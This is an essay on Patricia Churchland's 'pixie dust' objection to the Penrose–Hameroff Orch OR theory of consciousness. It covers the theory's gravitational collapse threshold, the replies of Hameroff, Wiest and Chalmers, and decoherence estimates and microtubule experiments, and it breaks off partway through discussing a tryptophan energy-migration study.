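# Patricia Churchland's "pixie dust" objection to the Penrose–Hameroff theory of consciousness

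## What does Orch OR claim, and what did Churchland object to?

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is a theory of consciousness that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff put forward in the mid-1990s. They locate consciousness in quantum events inside microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that give cells their shape. Most scientists look for it in the signals that neurons send one another. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, who works closely with neuroscience, sided with the majority in April 1996. She wrote that quantum coherence in microtubules explains about as much as pixie dust in the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on their signals. Quanta Magazine (2016) still quoted the phrase as the memorable verdict on the theory.

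Churchland did think the evidence for Orch OR was missing, but she made that complaint separately. The pixie dust line expresses a different objection, though it is easily mistaken for a joke about missing evidence.

### The theory

A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a single state that combines several alternatives, such as two positions. Nobody sees a table or a cat in such a state. The equation that governs quantum states never leaves only one alternative, yet every measurement gives a single result. Physicists call the change from several alternatives to one "collapse" or "reduction", and they disagree about how it happens. According to one old interpretation, collapse needs a conscious observer. Penrose instead claims that collapse is a physical event that happens by itself (hence "objective reduction") and that consciousness comes from it.

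His threshold for collapse rests on gravity. In Einstein's general relativity a mass curves the spacetime around it, so a mass in two places at once goes with two slightly different curvatures. Hameroff and Penrose (1996), in *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, describe the result as a blister in spacetime. The blister grows to a critical size, and then one alternative survives and the other vanishes. The time this takes is

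τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where τ is the average time to collapse, ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the superposition. Roughly, E_G is the energy it would cost to pull one copy of the mass away from the other against their mutual gravity. The average works like a half-life, as Hameroff and Penrose (2013), in *Consciousness in the universe*, explain, with individual collapses falling at random around it. By their reckoning an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

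Hameroff and Penrose add to this speculative physics the postulate that every such collapse carries a tiny element of experience, which they call proto-consciousness and treat as a basic feature of spacetime, perhaps on a par with mass or charge. In ordinary matter, the random surroundings cause the collapse, and the experience has no content. A fully conscious moment requires a superposition that is "orchestrated", meaning organised to carry and process information, and that stays isolated from its surroundings long enough to reach the threshold on its own. The main physical dispute about the theory is whether a warm, wet brain could hold off decoherence, the loss of usable coherence to the surroundings, for that long.

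Hameroff and Penrose propose that quantum superpositions form in tubulin, the protein that makes up the walls of microtubules. Each tubulin can take one of two states, and so could be in a superposition of both. (In the first version the states were two shapes of the protein; later they preferred two orientations of an electric or magnetic dipole.) While the superposition lasts, vast numbers of tubulins compute together, which Hameroff and Penrose equate with preconscious processing. The superposition then collapses into one pattern of tubulin states, which affects whether neurons fire. In their account, each collapse is a conscious moment, and a series of them makes up the stream of consciousness. Penrose also proposes that the selection of a pattern is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce it, for reasons he draws from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof.

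### What the threshold demands of a brain

Rearranged as E_G ≈ ħ/τ, the formula gives the energy for any chosen collapse time. The 40-per-second brain rhythm that Hameroff and Penrose regard as the best measurable correlate of consciousness has a period of 25 milliseconds, so E_G is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ divided by 0.025, or about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. For half a second, it is about 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. A superposition with twenty times the energy collapses in a twentieth of the time, so larger superpositions collapse sooner.

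The larger of these two energies is about a trillionth of the thermal energy of a single molecular motion at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose accept that E_G is far smaller than any energy in biochemistry, but deny that it needs to be comparable. In their theory, E_G is an uncertainty in energy that sets the timing of the collapse, and it does not itself move anything.

In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, the chapter that set out the model, Hameroff and Penrose calculated how many tubulins must be in superposition for it to collapse after half a second. They assumed that the two states of a tubulin displace its atomic nuclei by more than a nuclear radius. Each carbon nucleus then contributes an energy of Gm²/a, or roughly 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the nucleus and a its radius. Collapse after half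 a second therefore needs on the order of 10¹³ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as some 9,000 carbon nuclei, which gives about a billion tubulins. The answer depends heavily on how one pictures the mass. If each tubulin is a pair of smooth spheres, the same calculation gives 6 × 10¹³ tubulins, sixty thousand times as many. Hameroff and Penrose used the nuclei because that picture yields the most energy, and the largest contribution should dominate.

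| Time to collapse | E_G | What Hameroff and Penrose think it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ J | about 10⁹ tubulins |
| 25 milliseconds | 4.2 × 10⁻³³ J | about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, in perhaps 20,000 neurons |
| 10⁻⁸ seconds | 1.05 × 10⁻²⁶ J | microtubules in about 10⁹ neurons |

The 2013 review points out that its figure of 20,000 neurons falls within the 10,000 to 100,000 that other theorists assign to a working group of brain cells. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because no measurement fixes the fraction of tubulins that are coherent, and different assumptions can give almost any neuron count. The review assumes a billion tubulins per neuron, of which 0.1 percent are coherent. The original chapter assumed ten million per neuron and, in one example, 1 percent coherent. With the older tubulin count and the newer percentage, a 25-millisecond event would require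 two million neurons.

The last row comes from a revision that Hameroff and Penrose introduced in the review. In this version, the slow rhythm of consciousness is a beat, whose frequency is the difference between those of two much faster vibrations. For example, vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz produce a beat of 40 cycles a second. Coherence then has to last only a tiny fraction of a millisecond, which is far more plausible in a brain, but the superposition has to involve about one percent of the brain's neurons. Hameroff and Penrose call all these numbers "extremely rough".

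### The exchange of April 1996

Churchland's sentence appeared in *Times Higher Education* on 5 April 1996, opposite the piece in which Hameroff and Penrose described their spacetime blisters. In that piece, they presented the theory as a form of panpsychism, the view that experience is built into physical reality. They granted that it depended on "some unproven assumptions" and claimed three advantages for it: it was specific, it was an attempt to address the nature of experience directly, and quantum coherence has a global unity, as consciousness does. Churchland (1996) argued against the theory in *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?* She and the philosopher Rick Grush had already criticised it in 1995, and Penrose and Hameroff had replied.

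That same month the University of Arizona, where Hameroff taught, held the second Tucson conference on consciousness. *Toward a Science of Consciousness II* (Hameroff, Kaszniak and Scott, 1998) collects papers from the conference and includes Churchland's chapter "Brainshy: Non-Neural Theories of Conscious Experience", which writers usually cite for the pixie dust line. *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) quotes the passage from page 121, and it matches the newspaper article of two years earlier word for word.

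The chapter criticizes more views than the article does. Hameroff's response, *More neural than thou (reply to churchland)*, lists three: David Chalmers's suggestion that information is a fundamental ingredient of the world, John Searle's view of consciousness as an intrinsic property of the brain, and Orch OR. Hameroff calls the position Churchland argues from "neuralism", the belief that the activity of neurons and their networks will completely explain conscious experience.

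### Her three tests

The 1996 article opens with cases in which awareness is missing. Churchland does not notice the smell of cinnamon when she is asleep, or her tongue moving when she is absorbed in a video game. A stroke can leave someone paralysed and unaware of it. For Churchland, a science of consciousness starts by asking what differs in the brain between being aware of a stimulus and being unaware of it.

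She then proposes to check Orch OR as an engineer checks a design, before anyone spends time on the details. She asks whether there is hard evidence for it, whether anyone can test it, and whether, if true, it would clearly explain what it is supposed to explain.

Churchland finds very little evidence for the theory. She reports that mathematicians generally reject the conclusions Penrose draws from Gödel's theorem, and she calls the link between the theorem and smelling cinnamon "obscure at best". Hameroff thinks anaesthetics act on microtubules, but this had only indirect support, and the better evidence pointed to proteins in the neuron's outer membrane. The evidence in 1996 showed only that quantum coherence *might* occur. She considers the obvious things that could disrupt it, such as charged atoms inside the tube or the far larger electrical signals in the nearby membrane, and in each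 case finds only that they might not.

The theory does no better on testability. Experimenters study microtubules in a dish. If they found no coherence there, a defender could say that microtubules behave differently in a living animal, where nobody could check. A negative result would then not count against the theory. This objection is fair for the biological half of the theory as it stood in 1996, but it does not apply to the gravitational half, which can be tested without a brain. In their review, Hameroff and Penrose describe a suitable experiment, which would hold a crystal cube ten micrometres wide in a superposition of two places, a nucleus's width apart, for seconds or perhaps minutes, to see whether it collapses when the theory predicts.

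Then she asks whether any of it, "supposing it to be true", would help explain recall of past events, the filling in of the blind spot (the gap in each eye's view that we never notice), hallucinations, or the effects of attention on what we sense. She thinks a defender can only answer, "Somehow, it might". The lack of relevant data is "frustrating enough", she concludes, "but the explanatory vacuum is catastrophic." Her famous line comes next: "Pixie dust in the synapses is about as explanatorily powerful as quantum coherence in ..."

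### Lack of evidence and lack of explanation

The first two tests make up an evidential objection, that there is no good evidence that the quantum events Orch OR needs occur in the brain, and no good way to look for it. The third is an explanatory objection, that such events, even if real, would not explain any feature of conscious experience. The pixie dust sentence states the explanatory objection, since it is about explanatory power and comes directly after a question that grants that the theory is true.

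If a laboratory found that twenty billion tubulins in a waking brain stay coherent for 25 milliseconds and then collapse at the predicted time, the evidential objection would be seriously weakened. Churchland could still ask why one collapse comes with the smell of cinnamon and another with the smell of coffee, why someone playing a video game stops feeling their tongue, or why a collapse comes with any experience at all. Hameroff and Penrose answer the last question by postulating that experience belongs to collapse as a basic fact of physics. This tells us where they think experience happens, but not how a physical event gives rise to it.

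The comparison to pixie dust is unfair in one respect, because Orch OR ties a physical quantity to a feature of experience. In the original chapter, a normal input recruits a billion tubulins, and collapse comes after 500 milliseconds. A sudden, intense input recruits ten billion, and collapse comes after 50 milliseconds. The chapter identifies the result with "heightened" experience, but it gives no reason why a quicker collapse should feel more vivid.

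A defender might also object that Churchland criticized the theory for failing to explain recall and the blind spot, which it was not meant to explain. Hameroff and Penrose set out to explain the unity of experience, the passage from preconscious to conscious processing, free will, non-computable thought and the nature of experience itself. The objection seems reasonable for recall and the blind spot, but much weaker for attention. Whether a stimulus passes from preconscious processing into awareness often depends on attention, so a theory of that passage should address it.

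Litt and colleagues also ask what makes the microtubules in brains special, since microtubules occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms and their distribution in neurons is unexceptional. They ask whether carrots and rutabagas are conscious too. Hameroff and Penrose would answer that neurons arrange and stabilise their microtubules in unusual ways. Litt and colleagues also compare quantum accounts of the mind with an attempt to explain how birds fly by describing the atomic bonds in their feathers. A wing depends on those bonds, but its shape, stiffness and strength are what explain flight.

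The analogy is good up to a point, but it is persuasive partly because we already have a theory that explains flight at the level of wings. Nobody has an equivalent theory of consciousness at the level of neurons, as Churchland readily admits.

### What she concedes, and why she stays with neuroscience

Churchland writes that she shares Penrose's perplexity, and she thinks nearly all neuroscientists do too. Cognitive neuroscience has no conceptual framework for explaining how experience depends on the brain. It also lacks one for most other higher functions, such as how people recall the punch line of a joke they heard last month, how typing becomes automatic, and how the eyes move in reading. She also applauds Penrose and Hameroff for their boldness, because most new ideas fail and it would be bad for science if every outlandish one were rejected at the outset.

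If neither side can explain consciousness, why look to neurons for an explanation? Part of the answer is that neuroscientists can at least run experiments on the cinnamon problem, comparing brains that notice a stimulus with brains that don't. Churchland gave the rest of the answer in a talk at the Tucson conference, which she published as a paper.

In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Churchland (1996) mainly criticizes Chalmers, who had separated the "hard problem" of why there is experience at all from the "easy" problems of memory, attention and the control of movement. She worries that once consciousness is set apart as the one deep mystery, it seems to call for a "humdinger" of a solution. Her first example of where people look for one is quantum mechanics.

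To her this is an argument from ignorance. She holds that mystery reflects the state of our knowledge and is not a property of the thing that puzzles us, so our failure to understand something shows only that we do not understand it. When she heard an odd rapping in the woods one night, not knowing the cause gave her no reason to suspect anything other-worldly; it might have been a raccoon at the compost bin. Her high school biology teacher could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules and concluded that life needed something beyond chemistry, but this showed only the limits of the teacher's imagination.

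People are also not good at predicting which problems will be hard to solve. Scientists once thought it would be extremely hard to find out what stars are made of, because nobody could fetch a sample, but they later found out by analyzing starlight. Before 1953, many biologists expected to have to explain how proteins fold before they could explain heredity, but the discovery of DNA's structure allowed them to explain heredity first.

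One of Churchland's examples also shows that a problem sometimes does need a radical solution. Astronomers thought a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit was a minor nuisance that better data would clear up, but it took Einstein's revolution in physics to explain it. Churchland can accept this because her claim is modest. She says she does not know enough to tell whether consciousness will need a radical solution, but she denies that our present bafflement is a reason to expect one.

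The point that ignorance proves nothing seems to me logically right against anyone who invokes quantum mechanics *because* consciousness is baffling. But Penrose also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computation could do what a mathematician does when she understands a proof. The point about ignorance doesn't answer that argument, and anyone who wants to reject it has to find the step that fails.

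## How did Hameroff and Penrose reply, and do the replies answer her?

Rick Grush and Churchland looked for that faulty step in their 1995 paper *Gaps in Penrose's Toilings*, which also criticized the claims about microtubules. Penrose and Hameroff replied the same year in *What 'Gaps'?*, calling the criticism "highly misleading and, in some important respects, factually incorrect". Penrose answered the objections about logic and physics, mostly by pointing to places in his book *Shadows of the Mind* where he had already dealt with them. Hameroff answered the objections about biology, including one that involved a gout medicine.

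### A drug that takes microtubules apart

If consciousness happens in microtubules, breaking up the microtubules in someone's brain should end or badly impair it. Colchicine binds to tubulin and makes microtubules fall apart, yet patients who are prescribed it for gout stay conscious. Grush and Churchland offered the drug's effects as physiological evidence against the theory, and Hameroff replied that they had seriously misunderstood that evidence.

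He has a good case about gout patients. Little of a swallowed dose of colchicine gets into the brain, and the microtubules in mature neurons are sturdier than those in dividing cells. A patient on the drug may still have nearly all of their brain's microtubules, in which case their staying awake doesn't show that consciousness can do without them. When researchers put colchicine directly into rats' brains, the rats' memory suffers.

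But ordinary neuroscience predicts that too. Neurons move supplies to their synapses along microtubules, and a neuron that loses its microtubules can no longer do this. Dahlstöm, Heiwall and Larsson (1975) injected colchicine into the sciatic nerves of living rats and compared it with a related molecule that sticks to cell membranes about as well but binds very differently to microtubule protein. Colchicine was far better at blocking the movement along the nerve of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, and of the enzymes that make it and break it down. So colchicine in the brain should impair a rat's thinking whether Churchland or Hameroff is right.

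If an animal stayed alert after colchicine had destroyed its neurons' microtubules, that would therefore come close to refuting Orch OR, but if it passed out, the question would stay open. To get evidence for the theory, an experimenter would have to remove the microtubules quickly and measure how long consciousness lasted. Synapses should take a while to run down once supplies stop arriving, but collapses in microtubules would stop at once. If consciousness vanished within seconds while the neurons went on signalling normally, Churchland would have a hard time explaining it.

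Even then, the result would show only that microtubules matter to consciousness. It would not say why anything that happens in them is felt.

### Looking inside the neuron

Hameroff accuses Churchland of "neuralism" in his 1998 reply, *More neural than thou (reply to churchland)*. He means that she stops too soon, at networks of neurons and the chemicals that cross their synapses, and sees no need to look deeper.

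This makes her sound more certain than she was. In the newspaper article, Churchland asked whether her own approach was "hogwash" and answered "Possibly". She ended by saying she was inclined to pin her hopes on cognitive neuroscience, which is a much weaker claim than that neurons will explain everything.

Hameroff may well be right that neurons do more internally than standard models allow. His favourite example is the paramecium, a single cell that swims, finds food and mates, avoids predators and learns, without any synapses. In his memoir, *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* (2014), he attributes these abilities to its microtubules. He also recalls a dispute about the brain's computing power. Artificial intelligence researchers counted 100 billion neurons with a thousand synapses each, switching 100 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ operations a second. Hameroff counted a billion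 tubulins in each neuron, switching ten million times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second for one neuron and 10²⁷ for the brain.

He has kept up the complaint ever since. Hameroff (2022) asks whether neurons are really that simple, and the abstract of his OMCAN talk, *Neuroscience needs a revolution*, calls the usual picture "an absolute insult to actual neurons".

The memoir also contains the best objection to this line of reply. Before Hameroff had read Penrose, someone granted him all the computation in microtubules and asked how it would explain feelings such as love or pain. Hameroff writes that he didn't know and was "slightly shaken". This is Churchland's explanatory objection, and it applies even if microtubules provide a hundred billion times more computation. Hameroff accepted it some years before she published it.

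The same person told him to read Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, where he found the idea that each objective reduction is a moment of conscious experience. So by Hameroff's own account, going down from neurons to microtubules did not bring him closer to explaining experience, and he needed Penrose's postulate to do that. The paramecium doesn't help either. According to the 2022 paper, such cells manage their feats "whether conscious or not", and if microtubules can do clever things unconsciously, doing them isn't a sign of consciousness.

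### Pixie dust at the receptors

Litt and colleagues repeated the pixie dust line in 2006, in their paper against quantum computation in the brain. They hold that explaining a mental function means describing its mechanism, the organised parts and activities that regularly produce it. Their example is an ordinary computer. Electrons in its transistors obey quantum mechanics, but engineers design the circuits so that individual quantum events don't affect the result, and the logic gates explain how the machine adds. On this view, neurons explain thought in the same way.

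Hameroff replied in the same journal with *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer* (2007), this time addressing the pixie dust line directly. He argued that pixie dust that bound to receptors would be no different from a neurotransmitter. He has a point about feeling, since nothing in the chemistry of glutamate explains why we feel anything. But glutamate usually makes the next neuron more likely to fire, and another transmitter, GABA, usually makes it less likely. Pharmacologists can use such facts to predict what a drug will do. A dust that did all this would be a neurotransmitter and would explain whatever neurotransmitters explain, but the pixie dust in Churchland's joke has no known properties from which anyone could predict anything.

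Hameroff also said that neural computation has no explanatory power of its own for consciousness. Churchland had already conceded much of this in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* (1995), which makes the same admission even about walking and pole-vaulting. If neurons explained nothing about experience, both theories would fail to explain it, and her claim that Orch OR fails would still be true. Hameroff's reply would refute her only if she had rejected Orch OR because neuroscience already had the answer. It does challenge her advice to bet on neuroscience, which needs some reason to think that a neural theory will do better.

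His remaining complaint was that "quantum coherence" is the wrong description, because in Orch OR the coherent phase is preconscious and the conscious event is the collapse that ends it. He is correct, but the mistake is easy to forgive. Hameroff and Penrose put "Quantum Coherence" in the title of the chapter that set out the model, and in the newspaper piece opposite hers they offered the "global unity" of quantum coherence as a point in the theory's favour. The correction also doesn't help them much, because Churchland's objection is just as strong if "objective reduction" replaces "quantum coherence" in her sentence.

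### Wiest's argument from unity

A better reply would name something about experience that a quantum theory explains and a neural theory can't. Michael Wiest, a neuroscientist at Wellesley College, tries to do this in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). The paper's main philosophical argument starts from the unity of experience and does not depend on the experiments it reviews.

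When you look at an apple, neurons in one part of the brain respond to its colour and neurons in another to its shape, yet you see one red, round apple. Neuroscientists call the question of how this happens the binding problem. It is harder for anyone who thinks, as Hameroff and Penrose do, that small physical events carry small elements of experience, because they have to explain how countless separate elements combine into one experience. Philosophers call this the combination problem.

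Wiest argues that no classical system can solve it. In classical physics, everything that happens results from neighbouring parts acting on one another. The motions of the air molecules in a tornado therefore explain everything the tornado does, and Wiest concludes that "tornado" is only our name for a pattern. By the same argument, a classical brain would contain no real whole that could correspond to a whole experience.

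Quantum physics seems to have such wholes. Two particles are entangled when their joint state cannot be split into a separate state for each. Measurements on them can then match, even kilometres apart, in ways that no theory of separate parts with local influences can reproduce. Wiest proposes that the physical basis of a conscious moment is one entangled state of many microtubules, and that the state's unity becomes physically real when the state collapses.

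Wiest thinks this also explains how experience can be useful. If a whole does nothing beyond what its parts do, evolution cannot have favoured it, and it is a huge coincidence that fire hurts and ripe fruit tastes good. But an entangled state has effects as a whole, and it might, for instance, store more memories. Wiest notes that a standard classical model of memory with 100 neurons can reliably hold perhaps 15 or 20 patterns, while the capacity of one proposed quantum version grows exponentially. Natural selection could favour brains with such states, and unified experience would come with them.

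Litt and colleagues had already questioned whether brains need that kind of power. A method that is enormously better for large problems can have no advantage for small ones. For example, a method that takes 9,000 × n⁷ steps is slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps for every problem size n from 2 to 53. But their argument was about speed, while Wiest's example is about memory.

A more basic objection is that a classical theory could also just postulate that experience goes with certain patterns of neural firing. Wiest raises this objection himself and answers that a classical pattern has no real unity for the experience to match. That answer depends heavily on the tornado example. Wiest quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who had denied in 2000 that there was any binding problem. Tegmark's example is a guitar string, whose vibration is spread along the whole string but is simple if you describe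 the string by its vibrations and not point by point. Wiest replies that the point-by-point description is always available, so the larger object is never needed.

But something you can leave out of a description may still have effects. A tornado takes the roof off a house, and its molecules do so only because they are moving together as a tornado. By Wiest's reasoning, hearts don't pump blood and wings don't lift birds, because one could in principle follow the molecules in those cases too.

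Wiest's account of pain also has a gap. In his version of the theory, the mental property of a brain state never acts on its physical properties, so natural selection works only on the physical ones. An animal with the same quantum states as ours but with pain and pleasure swapped would pull its paw out of the fire just as fast. The only link Wiest offers between the physical state and the experience is unity, and pleasure is as unified as pain, so his account doesn't remove the coincidence he complained of.

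Wiest could reply that such an animal is impossible in our universe, as he says of philosophical zombies, creatures physically like us that have no experience. But he grants that zombies may still be conceivable, and he rules them out by postulating that matter has a mental property. A classical theorist could rule them out in the same way.

Still, this is much the best of the replies, because it commits the theory to a specific claim, which pixie dust could not do. It implies that the structure of entanglement in a brain should correspond to what the person experiences together. For example, if cutting the connection between someone's cerebral hemispheres produces two conscious subjects, there should be two separately unified states.

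### The smell of cinnamon

Churchland's own example is a harder test for the theory than the unity of consciousness. You notice the smell of cinnamon when you are awake but not when you are asleep. Neither side worked through the example in the 1996 exchange, but the theory is detailed enough for us to reconstruct an answer.

Suppose you are awake. Molecules from the cinnamon bind to receptors in your nose, and neurons carry the signal to the brain. According to Orch OR, signals arriving at synapses then tune the quantum states in the microtubules through proteins that link the microtubules together. (Hameroff compares these proteins to the frets of a guitar.) Some twenty billion tubulins stay in superposition for 25 milliseconds, reach the threshold and collapse, and you smell cinnamon. When you are asleep, the superposition is too small, or the surroundings break it up too early. The theory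 therefore does specify a difference between the two cases, since an orchestrated collapse that includes the cinnamon signal happens only when you are awake. Anyone who could detect these collapses could check this.

The video game is more awkward for Orch OR. The player is awake, so conscious collapses are happening all the time, and signals from her tongue still reach her brain. Orch OR requires that those signals stay out of the superposition that collapses, or at least add nothing to the experience. Presumably attention, acting through synapses, keeps them out. But Churchland's original question was how attention does that in the brain, and appealing to microtubules has not helped to answer it.

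If someone smells coffee instead of cinnamon, the number of tubulins, their gravitational self-energy and the 25 milliseconds can all stay the same. Only the pattern of tubulins has to change. Hameroff and Penrose wrote in 1996 that a collapse could select "the individual space-time geometry of experience", so perhaps cinnamon has one geometry and coffee has another. But they give no rule for deriving a smell from a geometry. A physicist who accepted the whole theory and had a complete list of someone's tubulin states could not work out from these whether the person was smelling cinnamon or hearing a bell. The physicist would have to find out which neurons the tubulins were in and what those neurons normally respond to.

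Wiest's version also depends on neural activity. He says that microtubules register the pattern of electrical activity across neurons through the calcium that enters active neurons. On this account, the details of the experience come from the neurons, and the quantum state at most binds those details together.

Neuroscience has no rule that leads from firing patterns to how a smell feels, either. But neuroscientists can test whether smells that people find similar have similar firing patterns. Orch OR does not yet add a prediction of its own.

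### Heat, molecules and what an identity explains

A defender could object that this asks for too much. The heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, so nobody expects physics to explain why the motion is accompanied by heat. If a conscious moment is likewise identical to an orchestrated collapse, it is a mistake to ask why experience comes with the collapse. Hameroff and Powell suggest something close to this when they describe matter and mind as two aspects of one reality, the quantum geometry of spacetime, with Penrose's objective reduction as the "psycho-physical bridge".

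The defender is right that a theory may end in an identity. Anyone who expects consciousness to turn out to be activity in neurons will eventually want to claim an identity too, so Churchland can't fairly object to Orch OR for doing so. She can still ask what the identity allows us to explain.

In the case of a gas, it explains a great deal. Gas molecules push on the walls of their container by hitting them. If each cubic metre holds n molecules of mass m, and v² is the average of their squared speeds, Newton's laws give the pressure:

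p = nmv²/3

Now identify temperature with the average energy of motion, so that mv²/2 = 3kT/2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting this gives

p = nkT

Doubling the absolute temperature of gas in a sealed container doubles its pressure, as a gauge confirms. The identity explains why this happens, which before was just a known fact about hot gases.

If a conscious moment is an orchestrated collapse, then besides the link between larger superpositions and quicker collapses, experience should come in separate moments and, if Wiest is right, each moment should be unified. But nothing follows about cinnamon and coffee, or about why the player stops feeling her tongue. Physicists could also measure temperature and pressure separately and check whether they matched the theory, whereas nobody has yet matched individual collapses in a person's brain with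 what that person experiences.

Wiest would instead end the questioning by treating the link between matter and experience as a new basic postulate. He points out that physicists have added basic properties before, such as electric charge. But charge came with a formula for the force between charged bodies that experimenters could test, whereas Wiest's mental property exerts no force on anything.

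### Chalmers finds the same gap in neurons

David Chalmers agrees with Churchland that quantum events in microtubules leave consciousness unexplained, but his reason also counts against her. Penrose doubts that computation could produce consciousness partly because it is hard to see why the computing could not all go on without any inner life. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, Chalmers (1995) points out that it is just as hard to see why quantum events in microtubules could not happen without it too. He finds neither proposed source of consciousness "appreciably better off than the other".

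Chalmers then separates *evoking* consciousness from *explaining* it. Almost everyone accepts that an exact duplicate of your brain would be conscious, so a brain is enough to evoke consciousness. But you could know every physical fact about that brain and still wonder how it evokes consciousness. According to Chalmers, Penrose argues about what evokes awareness and does not address what explains it.

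Chalmers says that neurophysiology, too, might evoke consciousness without explaining it. He concludes that any physical account needs a further element to explain how and why experience arises from the physical process.

The proto-consciousness that Hameroff and Penrose postulate is a further element of this kind, but then the postulate, not the quantum physics, has to explain experience. Chalmers has since taken seriously the idea that a quantum whole could answer the combination problem. In passages that Wiest quotes, he sees attractions in the idea but doubts that the brain has the stable entanglement it would need.

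Churchland rejects Chalmers's conclusion as an argument from ignorance, so she needs a reason for calling the same gap catastrophic in Orch OR. She doesn't have one on the question of why there is any experience at all. Neither neurons nor collapses currently explain that, and a defender of Orch OR can ask for the same patience that she asks for neuroscience. Her case is much stronger on smaller questions, such as why you notice the smell of cinnamon now but didn't an hour ago, because Orch OR's account of what someone is smelling relies on the same neurons that neuroscientists already study.

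## Have later experiments made Orch OR more credible?

When Churchland wrote in 1996, the evidence showed only that quantum coherence might occur in microtubules. Researchers have since experimented on purified microtubules and on anaesthetised animals. Defenders of Orch OR tend to cite the results together, though they support different claims. If a drug that binds microtubules changes how an animal responds to an anaesthetic, microtubules probably matter to anaesthesia, which opponents of the theory can accept. A quantum effect in purified tubulin shows that such effects can happen in the protein. Direct evidence for Orch OR would be a huge superposition of tubulins in a living brain that lasts until gravity collapses it, and nobody has observed one.

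### How long could coherence last?

Most critics rely on a calculation by Max Tegmark, the physicist with the guitar string. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, pictured a kink travelling along a microtubule, a place where the tube's electrical polarisation flips. He supposed that the kink was in two places at once, further apart than the 24-nanometre width of the tube. A nearby ion feels a different force from each of the two positions, so its motion soon depends on where the kink is, and the superposition loses its usable coherence. The time this takes is roughly

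τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

where a is the distance to the ion, m the ion's mass, k Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, N the number of elementary charges in the kink (about a thousand), g Coulomb's constant, q the charge of an electron and s the distance between the two positions. Tegmark got 10⁻¹³ seconds. He thought that no plausible change to the numbers would rescue the theory.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Orch OR has no such kink. In their version each tubulin is in two states at once, and the positions of its atomic nuclei differ between the two states by only about the width of a nucleus. That makes s, which is in the denominator, about ten million times smaller, so coherence lasts about ten million times longer. They also replaced the kink's charge with the electric dipole of a tubulin, and assumed that the surrounding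 medium weakens electrical forces tenfold. With these changes, they calculated a coherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

To get beyond that, they proposed that a gel of actin, another structural protein, surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the water near them. If the gel keeps disturbances ten times further away, coherence lasts about a thousand times longer.

| Calculation | Assumption | Coherence time | Compared with 25 milliseconds |
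|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | a kink in two places more than 24 nanometres apart | 10⁻¹³ s | 250 billion times too short |
| Hagan and colleagues | nuclei displaced by about their own width | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s | 250 to 2,500 times too short |
| Hagan and colleagues | the same, with gel and ordered water | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s | long enough over most of the range |

The corrected estimate reaches 25 milliseconds only with the gel. Later papers disagree about the corrected time. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives it as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which would be even shorter than Tegmark's estimate. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026) gives 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

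Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark used the wrong separation for Orch OR, but their own estimate has problems. It uses the dipole moment of a single tubulin, whereas a 25-millisecond collapse needs about twenty billion tubulins in one superposition. In Tegmark's formula, more superposed charge means faster decoherence, so one would expect a superposition of that size to decohere much sooner. They also object that Tegmark's formula wrongly predicts shorter coherence at lower temperatures. As they point out, their corrected formula has the same fault, so the objection applies equally to their own estimate.

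Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, disagreed with parts of both papers. They concluded that decoherence rules out the Penrose–Hameroff model, but not all quantum models of the brain.

Even the estimate without gel would allow the faster version of Orch OR, in which Ma and Wang put the collapses 10⁻⁷ seconds apart. But each of those collapses requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

Better calculations probably won't settle this, because they depend on conditions inside neurons that nobody has measured. In October 2026 Echternach was still calling for the first direct measurement of decoherence times in intact microtubules. He thinks the water next to the protein may shield it. In a recent experiment, water in channels about 1.5 nanometres high had a dielectric constant of roughly 1,030, compared with 74 in bulk water. A higher constant means weaker forces between charges. But the channel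 walls were made of boron nitride and graphite, and Echternach grants that nobody has tested whether water behaves this way against a protein. The confined water also conducted protons extremely well, and moving protons could be a new source of disturbance.

### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

The best laboratory evidence for quantum effects in microtubules comes from tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and then glows. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2022), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, studied how far the absorbed energy travels through the protein before it is lost.

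They attached a dye that drains energy from tryptophan and measured how much faster the tryptophan's glow faded as they added more dye. The farther energy travels, the more often it reaches a dye molecule and the sooner the glow fades. They calculated that energy travels 6.6 nanometres in a microtubule and 4 nanometres in free tubulin. A standard simulation, in which energy hops at random from one amino acid to the next, predicted 2.3 nanometres. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance in microtubules to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres.

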